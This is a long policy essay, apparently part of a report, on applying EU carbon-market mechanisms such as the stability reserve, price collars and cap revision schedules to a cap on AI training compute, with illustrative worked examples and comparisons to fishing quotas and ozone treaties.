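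Each year, the Commission counts the allowances in circulation. These are roughly all the allowances issued and foreign credits used since 2008, minus all emissions over the same period and minus the allowances already in the reserve. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) gives a supply of 20,593 million and a demand of 19,569 million, counting the savings from the second phase as part of the supply. That leaves about 1,023 million. The count then determines how many allowances governments will auction over twelve months from September:

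| Allowances in circulation | Change in auctions |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | Falls by 24% of the count |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Falls by the amount above 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Less than 400 million | Rises by 100 million from the reserve |

The reserve receives allowances that governments would otherwise have sold, so companies keep the allowances they already hold. The range in which the reserve makes no change leaves companies a working stock. Power companies in particular need this stock because they sell electricity years ahead and buy the allowances for it at the same time.

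The second row was added in 2023. Before that, a count just above 833 million led to a cut of about 200 million allowances, while one just below it led to none, so a tiny change in the number of allowances companies had saved could move the market. The cut now grows smoothly from zero at 833 million to 263 million at 1,096 million. That is also 24% of the count, so there is no jump there either.

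The latest count was the first to fall within this middle band, so governments will auction 190.5 million fewer allowances between September 2026 and August 2027. The reserve will take in 85 million fewer than the year before, when the cut was 275.5 million (Carbon Pulse, *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS*, 2026).

Since 2023, the reserve has also permanently cancelled any allowances it holds above a threshold. The original rule tied the threshold to the previous year's auctions, but the 2023 reform fixed it at 400 million. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*, the EU has cancelled more than 3 billion allowances this way, over twice the number in circulation at the latest count. Cancellation lowers the total that companies can ever emit, rather than only moving allowances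 from one year to another.

### The 2026 review

High energy prices turned governments against cancelling allowances. In April 2026 the Commission proposed ending cancellation and keeping the extra allowances for times of shortage. On 20 October Parliament and the member states agreed to keep cancellation but raise its threshold from 400 million to 700 million allowances. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*, a machine-written summary of parliamentary data. The Council had promised to endorse the text but had not yet formally done so.

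The reserve held 400 million allowances at the start of 2026 and, on the published schedule, will take in about 247 million during the year, bringing the total to about 647 million. The EU would cancel those 247 million in January 2027 under the old threshold of 400 million, but none if the new threshold of 700 million is in force by then.

A larger reform is still under negotiation, and EU leaders hope to agree on it by the end of March 2027. ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) describes the Commission's plan of 17 July, which would halve the intake rate to 12% from 2028. The full rate would then apply above 947 million allowances instead of 1,096 million, again to avoid a jump. When the count is between 300 and 400 million, the reserve would release only enough to bring it back to 400 million, instead of a fixed 100 million. From 2029 all the thresholds would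 fall by 4% a year, since a market with a shrinking cap needs a smaller working stock.

Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026), in *Out of balance*, welcome the falling thresholds and the gradual release. But they think the lower intake rate would leave the reserve less able to absorb a surplus, and they expect a large one in the 2030s because the plan also slows the decline of the cap. Sandbag's *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026) makes the same criticism using a broader measure of the surplus. Sandbag, a campaign group, counts 874 million allowances in circulation, fewer than the Commission does, because it treats past purchases by airlines differently. It then adds the allowances held in various official reserves, for a total of 1,902 million, or 1.7 years of emissions. This would rise to 5.6 years by 2040 if emissions fell as planned. Both analyses came out before the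 October deal and assume an end to cancellation.

Traders hardly reacted to the plan. Allowances cost about 79 euros on the day of the proposal, and S&P Global reports that an early rise of 2% faded by the afternoon. An analyst it quoted said the market had largely expected the lower intake rate. The count was likely to be below 833 million by 2028 anyway, in which case the rate would make no difference.

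### How a later fall in demand can raise emissions

Before the reserve could cancel allowances, a national policy such as closing coal plants did not reduce total emissions in the EU market, because the closed plants' allowances went to someone else. Economists call this the waterbed effect. Perino (2018) explained in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* that cancellation changes this. If a coal plant closes now, its unused allowances add to the count, the reserve takes in part of them, and the EU cancels that part. At an annual intake rate of 24%, an extra allowance that companies keep for five years leads the reserve to withdraw 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 0.75, of an allowance.

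Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl found in *An Endogenous Emissions Cap Produces a Green Paradox* (2021) that the same rule can have the opposite effect when demand falls later. Suppose a government announces today that it will close its coal plants in ten years. Companies expect allowances to be cheap by then, so they save fewer and sell or use more now, which lowers today's price and raises today's emissions. Because the count of saved allowances shrinks, the reserve takes in less and the EU cancels fewer allowances, so a policy meant to cut total emissions raises them.

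A two-year example, using the slack and busy years from the previous section, shows the size of the effect. The government issues 100 allowances each year, developers can save them freely, and the interest rate is zero. At the end of the first year, the regulator counts the saved allowances, cuts the second year's auction by 24% of that number, and cancels the allowances it withholds. A new safety rule reduces the compute developers would use at any given price by 20 units, in either the first year or the second.

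| Case | Saved in first year | Cancelled | Total used over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety rule | 45.5 | 10.9 | 189.1 |
| Rule reduces first-year demand by 20 | 56.8 | 13.6 | 186.4 |
| Rule reduces second-year demand by 20, announced in advance | 34.1 | 8.2 | 191.8 |

*Illustrative figures, in units of compute.*

Under the reserve, the same rule lowers total compute by 2.7 units if it applies at once and raises it by 2.7 if developers anticipate it. A plain cap would have kept the total at 200 in every case, so the reserve still reduces compute overall, but it works better with policies that act early than with those announced in advance.

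The main reply is that the perverse effect requires companies to adjust their savings today because of something they expect many years from now. Quemin and Trotignon (2021), in *Emissions Trading with Rolling Horizons*, found that a model in which companies look only a limited number of years ahead explains the EU market's past better than one in which they foresee everything. Such companies would ignore a coal closure planned for the distant future, so the perverse effect would largely disappear, but they would still take into account a closure three years away.

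The effect also depends on the count and on how many allowances the reserve holds. While the count is between 833 and 1,096 million, each extra allowance that companies use instead of saving reduces the intake by one, and each extra allowance they save increases it by one. Above that band, the change is only 0.24. But as long as the reserve holds less than its new threshold of 700 million, the EU cancels nothing, and allowances that the reserve absorbs may come back later. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on which years one looks at. I see no good evidence of how large it has been in practice, and models differ in how far ahead they assume companies plan.

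### A low price can mean two opposite things

Suppose the price of a compute allowance falls from 25 million dollars to zero and developers use only 93 of their 100 units. Investors may have lost interest in AI, and each unit of compute may be worth half as much as before. Or algorithms may have become twice as efficient, as in the earlier case where η is 0.5, so developers need less compute for what they want to do. If running costs are the same, both cases give the same price and number of unused allowances.

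In the slump, effective compute falls from 100 base-year units to 93. The government has no urgent reason to tighten the cap, though it may want to keep the surplus from building up. After the improvement in algorithms, effective compute is 185, and holding it at 100 would require cutting the cap by half. A price floor or a stability reserve would respond the same way in both cases, so it would be unnecessarily strict in the slump and probably too lenient after the improvement in algorithms.

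High prices are just as hard to interpret. Developers may have found a profitable use for AI that does little harm, such as better accounting software, or they may be racing to build the most capable model. Releasing more allowances makes sense in the first case but would intensify the race in the second.

This problem hardly exists for carbon. A low carbon price may come from a recession or from cheap wind power, but a tonne does the same damage either way, and the government can safely tighten the cap.

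### What a fixed price allows when algorithms improve

If running costs are negligible and the regulator keeps the allowance price constant, the price formula from the section on technical progress implies that compute use changes in proportion to A^(η−1), where A is algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is compute use multiplied by A, so it changes in proportion to A^η. The table starts from 100 units at 25 million dollars and then triples A.

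| After algorithmic efficiency triples | η = 2 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price under a plain cap of 100 | 43 | 8 |
| Effective compute under a plain cap | 300 | 300 |
| Compute used if the price stays at 25 | 300 | 58 |
| Effective compute if the price stays at 25 | 900 | 173 |
| Price needed to hold effective compute at 100 | 75 | 75 |

*Illustrative figures. Prices are in millions of dollars.*

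With η at 2, developers would bid the price up to 43 million dollars an allowance. To hold it at a hard ceiling of 25 million, the regulator would have to sell another 200 allowances, which would triple compute use and multiply effective compute by nine. The ceiling would release the most extra allowances when algorithms improve fastest. The regulator would also collect 5 billion dollars from the extra sales, which would give the government an incentive to keep the ceiling when it might otherwise reconsider.

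When η is 0.5, the price under a plain cap falls, so a ceiling has no effect. With a price floor of 25 million, the regulator has to withhold 42 of the 100 allowances, and effective compute rises 1.73-fold instead of threefold. If η is below 1, a floor therefore offsets part of algorithmic progress without anyone having to measure it.

The last row of the table holds for any η. Developers care about what they pay for effective compute, so the price per unit of compute has to rise as fast as algorithmic efficiency to keep them from wanting more. California's limits rise by 5% a year plus inflation. Limits on a compute price would have to triple each year at the historical rate of progress just to stay equally strict. If running costs aren't negligible, the rule applies to the full cost of a unit:

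allowance price = A × T − h,

where T is the full cost per unit in the base year and h is the current cost of chips and electricity. With T at 60 million dollars and h still at 35 million, a tripling of A calls for an allowance price of 145 million, almost six times the original 25 million. A price limit doesn't spare the regulator from estimating algorithmic progress. It moves the estimate from the cap to the price.

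### When is a price ceiling defensible?

By Weitzman's reasoning, a hard price ceiling, at which the government sells as many extra allowances as developers want, suits harms that grow steadily with total compute. Data centres' electricity use is one example, and the pace at which AI displaces workers may be another. If the government's estimate of these harms is roughly right, letting developers exceed the cap when compute is very valuable does no great damage.

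The answer changes if serious harm becomes possible only above a threshold. Suppose that threshold is 400 units of effective compute across the industry, and algorithmic efficiency triples with η at 2. The plain cap allows 300 units, while the hard ceiling allows 900. A ceiling backed by a reserve of 20 allowances lets effective compute rise to 360, which is still below the threshold, but it only reduces the price from $43 million to about $40 million. In this case, preventing harm conflicts directly with preventing high prices, and a small reserve mostly helps prevent harm.

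No regulator knows where such a threshold is, and a fixed reserve doesn't help if progress is faster than expected, since at 6× the plain cap already allows 600 units. The reserve's advantage is that the regulator knows its worst case in advance, at least in FLOP. If the regulator fills it from within the cap, by auctioning 90 allowances and keeping 10 back, the total never exceeds 100, whatever the price.

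The best argument for a hard price ceiling is political. A ceiling might have kept power stations in RECLAIM, the Los Angeles market that removed them when prices rose sharply. A compute cap that makes allowances ten times as expensive within a year would face similar pressure, and a government may prefer selling extra allowances at the ceiling price to suspending the cap. I think a limited reserve is still the better compromise for a cap meant to restrict capability, because it gives the government some allowances to release under pressure and forces an open decision before developers get more.

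If the worst harms come from single very large models, a limit on the size of each training run weakens the objection to hard price ceilings, because developers could use the extra allowances only for runs within that limit. Some of those runs would still be experiments that produce better algorithms.

### Could a stability reserve replace the collar?

A stability reserve modelled on the EU's depends on counting saved allowances, and there would be none to count if compute allowances expire at the end of the year, as the previous section recommended. The regulator could instead count unused allowances and sell fewer the next year, which is closer to the automatic correction proposed for first caps.

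If developers can save allowances, the count would often be large because better algorithms make allowances more useful later, which doesn't happen in carbon markets. In the earlier three-year example, developers saved 69 of their first 100 allowances for this reason. A reserve would count these savings as a surplus and withdraw some allowances. That is the right direction, but at a 24% rate it would withdraw only about 35 of the 300 over two years. If developers didn't change their plans, effective compute in the third year would be about 1,410 units, compared with 1,720 without the reserve and 900 without saving.

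When developers are racing, they use every allowance as soon as they get it. This keeps the stock of unused allowances small, so a rule like the EU's would release more in the middle of the race. A government could drop the release rule and keep only the withdrawals, but the reserve would then offer no relief in a real shortage.

The EU's reserve is also slow. The count for the end of 2025 came out at the end of May 2026 and affects auctions from September 2026 to August 2027, so the response comes 8 to 20 months after the date of the count. With algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute per FLOP would double before the response began and be about six times as high by its end. A compute regulator could count every month, because it would deal with far fewer companies, but then a single large training run could move the count from one band to another.

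The perverse effect would carry over too. If a government announced that stricter safety rules would apply in two years, developers would train more before the deadline and bank fewer allowances, so the stability reserve would withdraw fewer. Developers may be poor at predicting AI ten years ahead, but they can plan around a date set in law. An auction with a reserve price avoids this problem because an expected fall in demand lowers today's bids, and the regulator sells fewer allowances once bids reach the price floor.

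For these reasons, a rising auction floor looks like the more useful of the two tools for compute. The regulator would also keep a small reserve of allowances from within the cap for shortages.

### What compute rents show about demand

No allowance market exists to show how volatile compute prices would be, but developers already rent chips by the hour. According to Semafor, the rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips doubled in the months after February 2026. The rent for the older H100 rose 63% in a single month, according to Ornn, a start-up that collects rental prices. New chips usually make old ones cheaper, so such a steep rise suggests a severe shortage.

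These rents enter the price formula as h. At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, one unit of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, so each extra dollar of hourly rent adds about 7 million dollars to the cost of running a unit. At 5 dollars an hour, a unit costs about 35 million dollars to run. If the rent rose by 63% and the value of training didn't change, that cost would rise to 57 million dollars, and the price of an allowance would fall from 25 million to 3 million. With a collar of 15 to 35 million dollars, the price would reach the floor within a month.

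In practice, the value of training would probably rise along with rents, because strong demand is one reason rents go up. A training cap would also hold rents down by reducing demand for chips. The largest developers own chips or have long contracts, so a jump in rents would affect them less directly, although they could still earn the higher rent by letting others use their chips.

### Is there a reference price for compute?

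Several indices track compute rental prices, but they cover only part of the market. Ornn and its rival Silicon Data publish such indices, but neither has access to the private contracts of companies such as Google and Meta. Semafor reports that the indices rely on short-term prices from smaller cloud companies, and these prices tend to be more volatile. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* explains that a single price is hard to find because chips differ by model, server, location and length of rental, and because many buyers go through informal brokers who advertise on messaging apps.

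Exchanges want to build futures on these indices. A compute future is a contract that fixes a rental price for a later date. If the actual price is higher, the buyer receives the difference in cash, which offsets the higher cost of renting. CME Group (2026), the largest American derivatives exchange, announced its plans in May. In August, it set 5 October as the start date for two contracts, one for a month's rent of an H100 and one for a month's rent of the newer B200. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans contracts based on Ornn's index.

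Neither had launched by early December 2026. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives, didn't approve CME's contracts in time (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). The review now runs until 8 January 2027. CME's chief executive has complained about the delay because the prediction market Kalshi already offers a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

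The CFTC first asked for public comments on the underlying rental market, oversight and manipulation, customer protection, and futures that never expire, according to Reuters. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the agency had received more than 100 responses by late October. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* says the biggest question is whether compute is standardised and interchangeable enough for a futures market.

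Trading has started elsewhere. Architect offers compute futures on its exchange in Bermuda. On 3 December 2026 a venue regulated in Cyprus under EU rules listed contracts on four Nvidia chips, according to *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026), an announcement by the company that runs the venue's technology. The contracts settle against an index of the US price of a year's reserved capacity, based on verified deals and published prices. Their prices won't be dependable if few people trade them, and the announcement gives no trading volumes. The company had so far earned no share of trading fees from the contracts.

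A compute regulator could run a collar without any of these prices, by refusing low bids at its own auctions and selling from its own reserve. The indices would still help it set the floor. By the formula above, the floor should fall by about 7 million dollars for each dollar the hourly rent rises, and rise by the same amount for each dollar it falls. Futures would show the rent that traders expect in the coming year, so the regulator could announce the floor in advance. But a developer that both trains models and rents out chips could then lower the floor by pushing up the index, perhaps with a few expensive deals in a thin market. Until the indices include the largest contracts, the regulator would do better to base the floor on audited costs.

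## How should the cap be revised as technology changes?

The cap, like the price limits, would have to change with algorithmic progress. To keep effective compute constant, the government would have to cut a cap of 100 units to about 33 next year if algorithms improve threefold, or to about 17 if they improve sixfold. Legislators could write the cuts into law in advance, tie them to a measure of efficiency or to what new models can do, or leave them to an expert body.

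### The EU's fixed schedule

By law, the EU carbon cap falls each year by a percentage of the average yearly quantity of allowances in 2008–12, so the cut stays the same size as the cap shrinks. At the current rate of 4.3%, the cut is 84 million allowances a year, according to DEHSt's *Increasing Climate Protection Ambition*.

| Period | Yearly cut, as a share of the 2008–12 average |
|---|---|
| 2013–20 | 1.74% |
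| 2021–23 | 2.2% |
| 2024–27 | 4.3% |
| 2028–30 | 4.4% |
| 2031–35 (proposed) | 3.7% |
| 2036–40 (proposed) | 1.7% |

The EU had meant to keep the 2.2% rate until 2030. In 2023 it raised its target for the covered sectors from a 43% cut in emissions between 2005 and 2030 to a 62% cut, according to the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2023). The EU nearly doubled the yearly rate to match. It also took 90 million allowances out of the cap in 2024 and another 27 million in 2026, to make up for the years in which the cap had fallen too slowly.

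In July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing the cap's decline again after 2030, because the current rate would bring the cap to zero around 2040, further than the EU's climate target for that year requires (Mondaq's *EU ETS Review*). Italy, Poland and several industries had also complained that the carbon market made them less competitive. Spain warned that weakening it would punish companies that had invested early in cutting emissions (Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026)). By mid-November the EU was weakening the reform and putting the 2040 target at risk, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026). Setting the schedule in law has given companies some certainty, but only until the next revision.

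The law should cut the compute cap each year by a percentage of its current level, such as two-thirds, rather than by a fixed amount, as the EU does with its emissions cap. To offset a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, a cap of 100 units has to fall by 67 units in the first year, 22 in the second and 7 in the third. If it fell by 67 units every year, it would reach zero in the second.

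Such a schedule needs no measurement, so developers have no reason to hide anything or lobby anyone until the law comes up for revision. But revision is slow. The EU took 22 months to enact the Commission's 2021 proposal for a faster rate, and in that time algorithms improving threefold a year would multiply effective compute by about 7.5.

### A formula tied to measured efficiency

Instead of fixing the cuts in advance, the law could have the regulator calculate each year's cap from the latest measurement:

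next cap = current cap × intended growth in effective compute ÷ measured efficiency gain.

With a cap of 100, intended growth of 1.5 and a measured gain of 3, the next cap is 50.

The size of the revision depends as much on how fast the government wants capability to grow as on how algorithmic progress is measured. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 points a year, and better algorithms and data would have produced about 0.3 points of that with no growth in compute. By their central estimates, holding effective compute constant means cutting the cap by 83% a year, but a government that only wanted to halve the speed of progress, to 0.275 points a year, would have to cut it by 12% a year. The 12% figure is also uncertain. With the estimates from Llama 2, the regulator could raise the cap by about 8% a year, and with those from Llama 3.1 it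 would have to cut the cap by about 65%.

Errors compound if the regulator makes the same mistake every year. After n years,

effective compute ÷ target = (true gain ÷ measured gain)^n.

The table gives this ratio after three years for some of the estimates discussed earlier.

| Yearly gain the regulator measures | True gain 3× | True gain 6× | True gain 16× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1 | 8 | 152 |
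| 6× | 1/8 | 1 | 19 |
| 16× | 1/152 | 1/19 | 1 |

If the regulator measures 3× and the true figure is 6×, developers get eight times the intended effective compute. If it assumes 16× and the true figure is 3×, the cap is about 150 times too tight. It would then allow the whole industry about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP a year, little more than sixteen H100s can perform. No government would keep such a cap for long, so it would probably be suspended. A cap that is too loose is easier to tolerate and so more likely to last, and developers can keep the models they trained in the meantime.

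If the regulator has underestimated efficiency growth, it has to correct the cap's level as well as its rate of decline. Suppose it cuts the cap from 100 to 33 and then learns that efficiency rose sixfold. If it divides 33 by six to set the second-year cap, the result is 5.6, twice the 2.8 that the target requires. It also needs a one-off cut, like those the EU made in 2024 and 2026. One way to avoid accumulating such errors is to measure each year how much compute it takes to match the performance of the same base-year model, instead of multiplying yearly estimates of efficiency growth.

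### Late data and hidden methods

A measurement that arrives a year late does little harm while progress is steady, because last year's gain is a good guide to this year's, but it is dangerous if progress accelerates. Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method would detect an acceleration, using simulated data in which capabilities suddenly began improving twice as fast. With moderate noise, it detected the change within two to three months when all models sped up. But it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

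Applied to real data, the method showed that progress had sped up 1.95-fold around April 2024, just below the twofold threshold for a detection. A regulator that cut the cap at every alarm would often do so unnecessarily, so it would be more sensible to treat an alarm as a reason to inspect developers' recent work. The test might also work better under a cap, because the regulator would know how much compute developers had used and could attribute more of any change to their algorithms and data.

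Measurement also depends on developers, who have good reason to mislead the regulator. Suppose the first developer in the two-developer market finds a method that doubles efficiency. If it reports the method, the regulator halves the cap from 100 units to 50, and the allowance price rises from 25 million dollars to 50 million. The developer's yearly gain from training, after paying for its allowances, falls from about 2.1 billion dollars to 0.8 billion, before counting any benefit from the method. It would do better by not reporting the method and letting its models do badly on whatever test the regulator uses.

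Monitoring chips would not reveal every innovation. Nine of the 36 that Barnett catalogued took almost no compute to develop, so auditors could have checked every large experiment without finding them.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would partly address the need to revise the cap by requiring developers to hand over their training code, data and an estimate of the compute before any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could also ask for copies of the model during and after training. One purpose is to let the treaty's technical body track algorithmic progress that happens despite the treaty's research restrictions, and adjust the limits accordingly.

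A regulator with access to the code could repeat some runs itself. A run of 10^22 FLOP uses a thousandth of an allowance and would cost about 35,000 dollars at the running cost in the earlier illustration, so the regulator could afford hundreds of them. The main weakness is that runs this small could miss gains that appear only at larger scales.

### Triggers tied to capability tests

The government could also leave the cap alone until a model passes a certain test, such as completing a research project without help, and then halve the cap. This avoids having to estimate efficiency. It also covers improvements that don't show up in a count of training compute. Ansari lists several, including letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the first training stage. He cites the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who argues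 that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do rather than the compute used to train them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Tests can find dangerous capabilities only after the model has been trained, when the cap has already failed to prevent it. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful, and that no state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

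The trigger therefore has to be an earlier warning sign. Suppose the regulator chooses a test that models pass with a tenth of the effective compute needed to be dangerous. If the cap stays fixed and progress is threefold a year, the government has about two years between the warning and the danger. It has 15 months if progress is sixfold and ten months if it is sixteenfold. Those periods might be long enough for a prepared regulator, but nobody knows how to choose a test with a dependable margin.

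Developers would also have incentives to influence the test's result. A developer close to the trigger might hold back its best model, or run the test without its best methods. One that had already finished its training for the year might pass the test on purpose, because the cut would fall on rivals that still needed allowances.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using capability tests to adjust a compute limit, but not as the main trigger for a pause, because tests can't reveal dangers that nobody thought to look for. When a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best, the regulator would lower the limit. For example, if a new model matches last year's best on a broad set of tests with 40% of the compute, a limit of 10^26 FLOP might fall to 4 × 10^25. The proposal includes a substantial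 safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and it leaves open which tests to use.

Distillation complicates this rule. DistilBERT needed about 3% of the training compute of the model it was distilled from, and a regulator that applied that figure directly would cut the cap by 97%. Counting the larger model's compute as well avoids this problem. That method suits a cap meant to limit frontier models, but not one meant to stop others from reproducing a dangerous model.

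### Who may change the limit?

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the limit regularly and that regulators be able to act quickly. They take the EU's AI Act as their model. It allows the Commission to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold by a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within a few months. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

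Scher and colleagues would go further and let the head of the technical body change the compute limits immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto any decision.

Thirty days is a reasonable time for an emergency decision, since threefold yearly algorithmic progress raises effective compute by only about 10% in a month. The weak point is that the old limit returns if the two governments disagree, and each further month of deadlock makes it about 10% looser. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP low partly to leave room for algorithmic progress, but at that rate developers could match DeepSeek-R1 under the ceiling after about 15 months. It would be safer to write regular cuts into the treaty and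 require agreement to stop them, so that the limit keeps falling during a deadlock.

American export controls on supercomputers show how a technical limit can rise with the market. The United States required a licence to export computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The government repeatedly raised the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, from 7,000 in 1996 to 85,000 by early 2001. Ordinary business computers kept overtaking the limit, buyers could link several small machines together, and American manufacturers complained of losing sales. But a machine rated at 7,000 was as useful for designing weapons in 2001 as it had been in 1996.

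AI developers could argue for a higher compute limit as chips get cheaper and more companies reach it. The EU AI Act tells the Commission to keep its threshold in line with the "state of the art", which could mean raising it, because the best models use more compute, or lowering it, because reaching a given level of capability takes less. A law on a compute cap should state which quantity the regulator has to hold steady.

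The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, has a better procedure. Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years. If governments can't reach consensus on tighter limits for gases already covered, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can adopt them. The new limits bind every party six months after formal notice, without further ratification. The treaty first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

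Cheap substitutes for CFCs made those decisions much easier. Better algorithms are a kind of substitute for compute, since they let developers match last year's results with less of it. A cut that only offsets this progress would therefore leave developers able to do everything they could before. But AI developers want to build better models each year, whereas companies were content to make the same refrigerators with new gases. The United States and China would also be unlikely to let a majority of other countries set their limits.

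### Fishing days and potent gases

Technology has been loosening limits on fishing for decades. Many governments restrict fishing effort, such as the number of boats or the days they spend at sea, because days are easier to count than fish. But as skippers buy better engines, sonar and satellite navigation, they catch more fish per day. Biologists call this effort creep and usually estimate it at a few per cent a year. At 3% a year, the catch per day doubles in about 23 years, whereas algorithmic efficiency at its historical rate doubles in about eight months.

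The Vessel Day Scheme, which a group of Pacific island states has run since 2007, is the best-known tradable version. The group caps the number of days that large tuna boats may fish in its members' waters and divides those days among the members, who sell them to fishing companies and can also trade them with one another. A day at sea counts as one and a half days for a boat longer than 80 metres and as half a day for one shorter than 50 metres. This adjusts for a boat's size but not its equipment. Crews now use floating buoys that report by satellite how many fish are gathered beneath them, so a day with these buoys can be worth much more than a day without them.

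The treaties on industrial gases weight each substance by its potency. Under the Montreal Protocol, a tonne of halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts ten times as much as a tonne of the refrigerant CFC-11. A 2016 amendment added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and don't harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. HFCs are weighted by warming potential, which is 1,430 for HFC-134a and 675 for HFC-32. An allowance that covers one tonne of HFC-134a therefore covers about 2.1 tonnes of HFC-32, so companies have a reason to switch to the weaker gas. Scientists have since revised some of these figures, but the treaty keeps its original table so that companies don't face new weights every few years.

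A compute regulator could attach weights to training methods in the same way. A standard published method would have a weight of 1. A method that needed a third of the compute for the same result would have a weight of 3, so its user would surrender three times as many allowances per FLOP. The regulator could also give any undisclosed method a high default weight, such as 5. A developer whose secret method merited a weight of 3 would then save allowances by revealing it to the regulator in confidence, but one whose method merited 10 would keep it secret and surrender allowances at the default weight. To give every developer a reason to disclose, the regulator would have to set the default above the weight of any method a developer might be hiding, without knowing how good those methods are.

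Unlike the weights for gases, these weights would also depend on the size of the run and need constant revision. Weights might still work for a few large, well-understood differences, such as the precision of the arithmetic. Lowering the cap for everyone is a simpler way to handle the rest.

### Shares of the cap or fixed quantities?

The cost of lowering a cap depends partly on whether allowances are fixed amounts or shares of the total. When New Zealand introduced tradable fishing quotas in 1986, each quota was a permanent right to catch a fixed number of tonnes, so the government had to buy quotas back whenever it wanted a smaller total catch. It initially spent more than 40 million New Zealand dollars on this. Scientists then found that some valuable stocks, especially orange roughy, could support much less fishing than they had thought, and buying back more quotas would have been very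 expensive. In 1990, after agreeing on compensation with the industry, the government turned the quotas into percentages of the total catch, so that lowering the total automatically reduced every owner's tonnage.

The same arithmetic applies to compute. Suppose two developers hold permanent rights to 60 and 40 units a year, and the government wants to cut the cap from 100 to 33. At $25 million a unit, buying back 67 units would cost at least $1.675 billion for a single year, since the government's purchases would push up the price. If the developers instead hold 60% and 40% of the cap, their allowances fall to about 20 and 13 units and the government pays nothing. Compute cuts would be so large and frequent that fixed quantities would make the scheme unaffordable almost at once.

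If allowances are shares of the cap, their holders bear the risk of a cut. In a fishery, holders benefit later from a smaller catch today, because the stock recovers and each share yields more fish. A compute cap has no stock to rebuild, so developers would have less reason to support a cut. They would also pay less for shares initially, because they would expect the compute each share allows to shrink.

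Auctioning allowances one year at a time avoids most of this, since the regulator can lower the cap by selling fewer allowances, without owing anyone anything. Where developers want some assurance about later years, the government could sell shares of a future cap. A buyer of 10% of the 2029 cap, whatever its size, would know its position relative to its rivals but not how much compute it would have. The law should also rule out compensation. The American statute behind the sulphur market states that an allowance is not a property right, so that the government can limit or cancel it.

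### How much notice should developers get?

Companies plan data centres years ahead, and a large training run can last months. If the regulator could halve the cap overnight, developers would hesitate to invest even in the training it wanted to allow. But algorithms keep improving between the announcement of a cut and the date it takes effect. The table shows how much effective compute would grow in that time if the cap stays fixed.

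| Notice | 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 years | 27 | 216 | 4,096 |

The carbon market can work with several years' notice. In 2023, for example, the EU decided how fast its emissions cap would fall from 2028. For compute, such long notice would defeat the purpose of revising the cap as technology changes.

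Writing a default schedule into the law would avoid most of the delay, because the regulator would then have to give notice only of changes to it. If the schedule cuts the cap by two-thirds a year and progress turns out to be sixfold, effective compute would double during a year's notice, instead of growing sixfold as it would without the schedule.

The law could also limit how far the regulator may depart from the schedule. For example, if one year's cap is 100 units, the law could require the next year's to be between 17 and 50. The regulator could then offset any rate of progress from 2× to 6× a year, and developers would know the worst case before they ordered chips. An emergency power like the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty could deal with faster progress. A falling default, a correction once or twice a year within known limits, and a rarely used emergency power would together suit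 compute better than any single method, because each covers a different kind of error.

Advance notice also matters when a cap is loosened. If the regulator found that progress was slower than expected and suddenly doubled the cap, the price of allowances would fall, and developers that had already bought some for the year would have overpaid. They would have much the same complaint that Spain made on behalf of companies that cut their emissions early.

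### When dangerous training becomes too small to monitor

If the cap keeps falling, exempt small users could eventually do as much training as the cap allows. Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. A group of sixteen costs about half a million dollars and can perform roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If a cap of 100 units falls by two-thirds a year, it will be 3.7 units after three years, and about 185 of these groups could together perform as much training as all the covered developers. The regulator would then have to bring them into the scheme or accept that the cap covered only part of the industry.

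The more serious limit comes when one exempt group can train a dangerous model by itself. If such a model needs D operations today, an unmonitored group can perform M in a year, and algorithms improve by a factor g each year, that point arrives after

t = ln(D/M) / ln(g) years.

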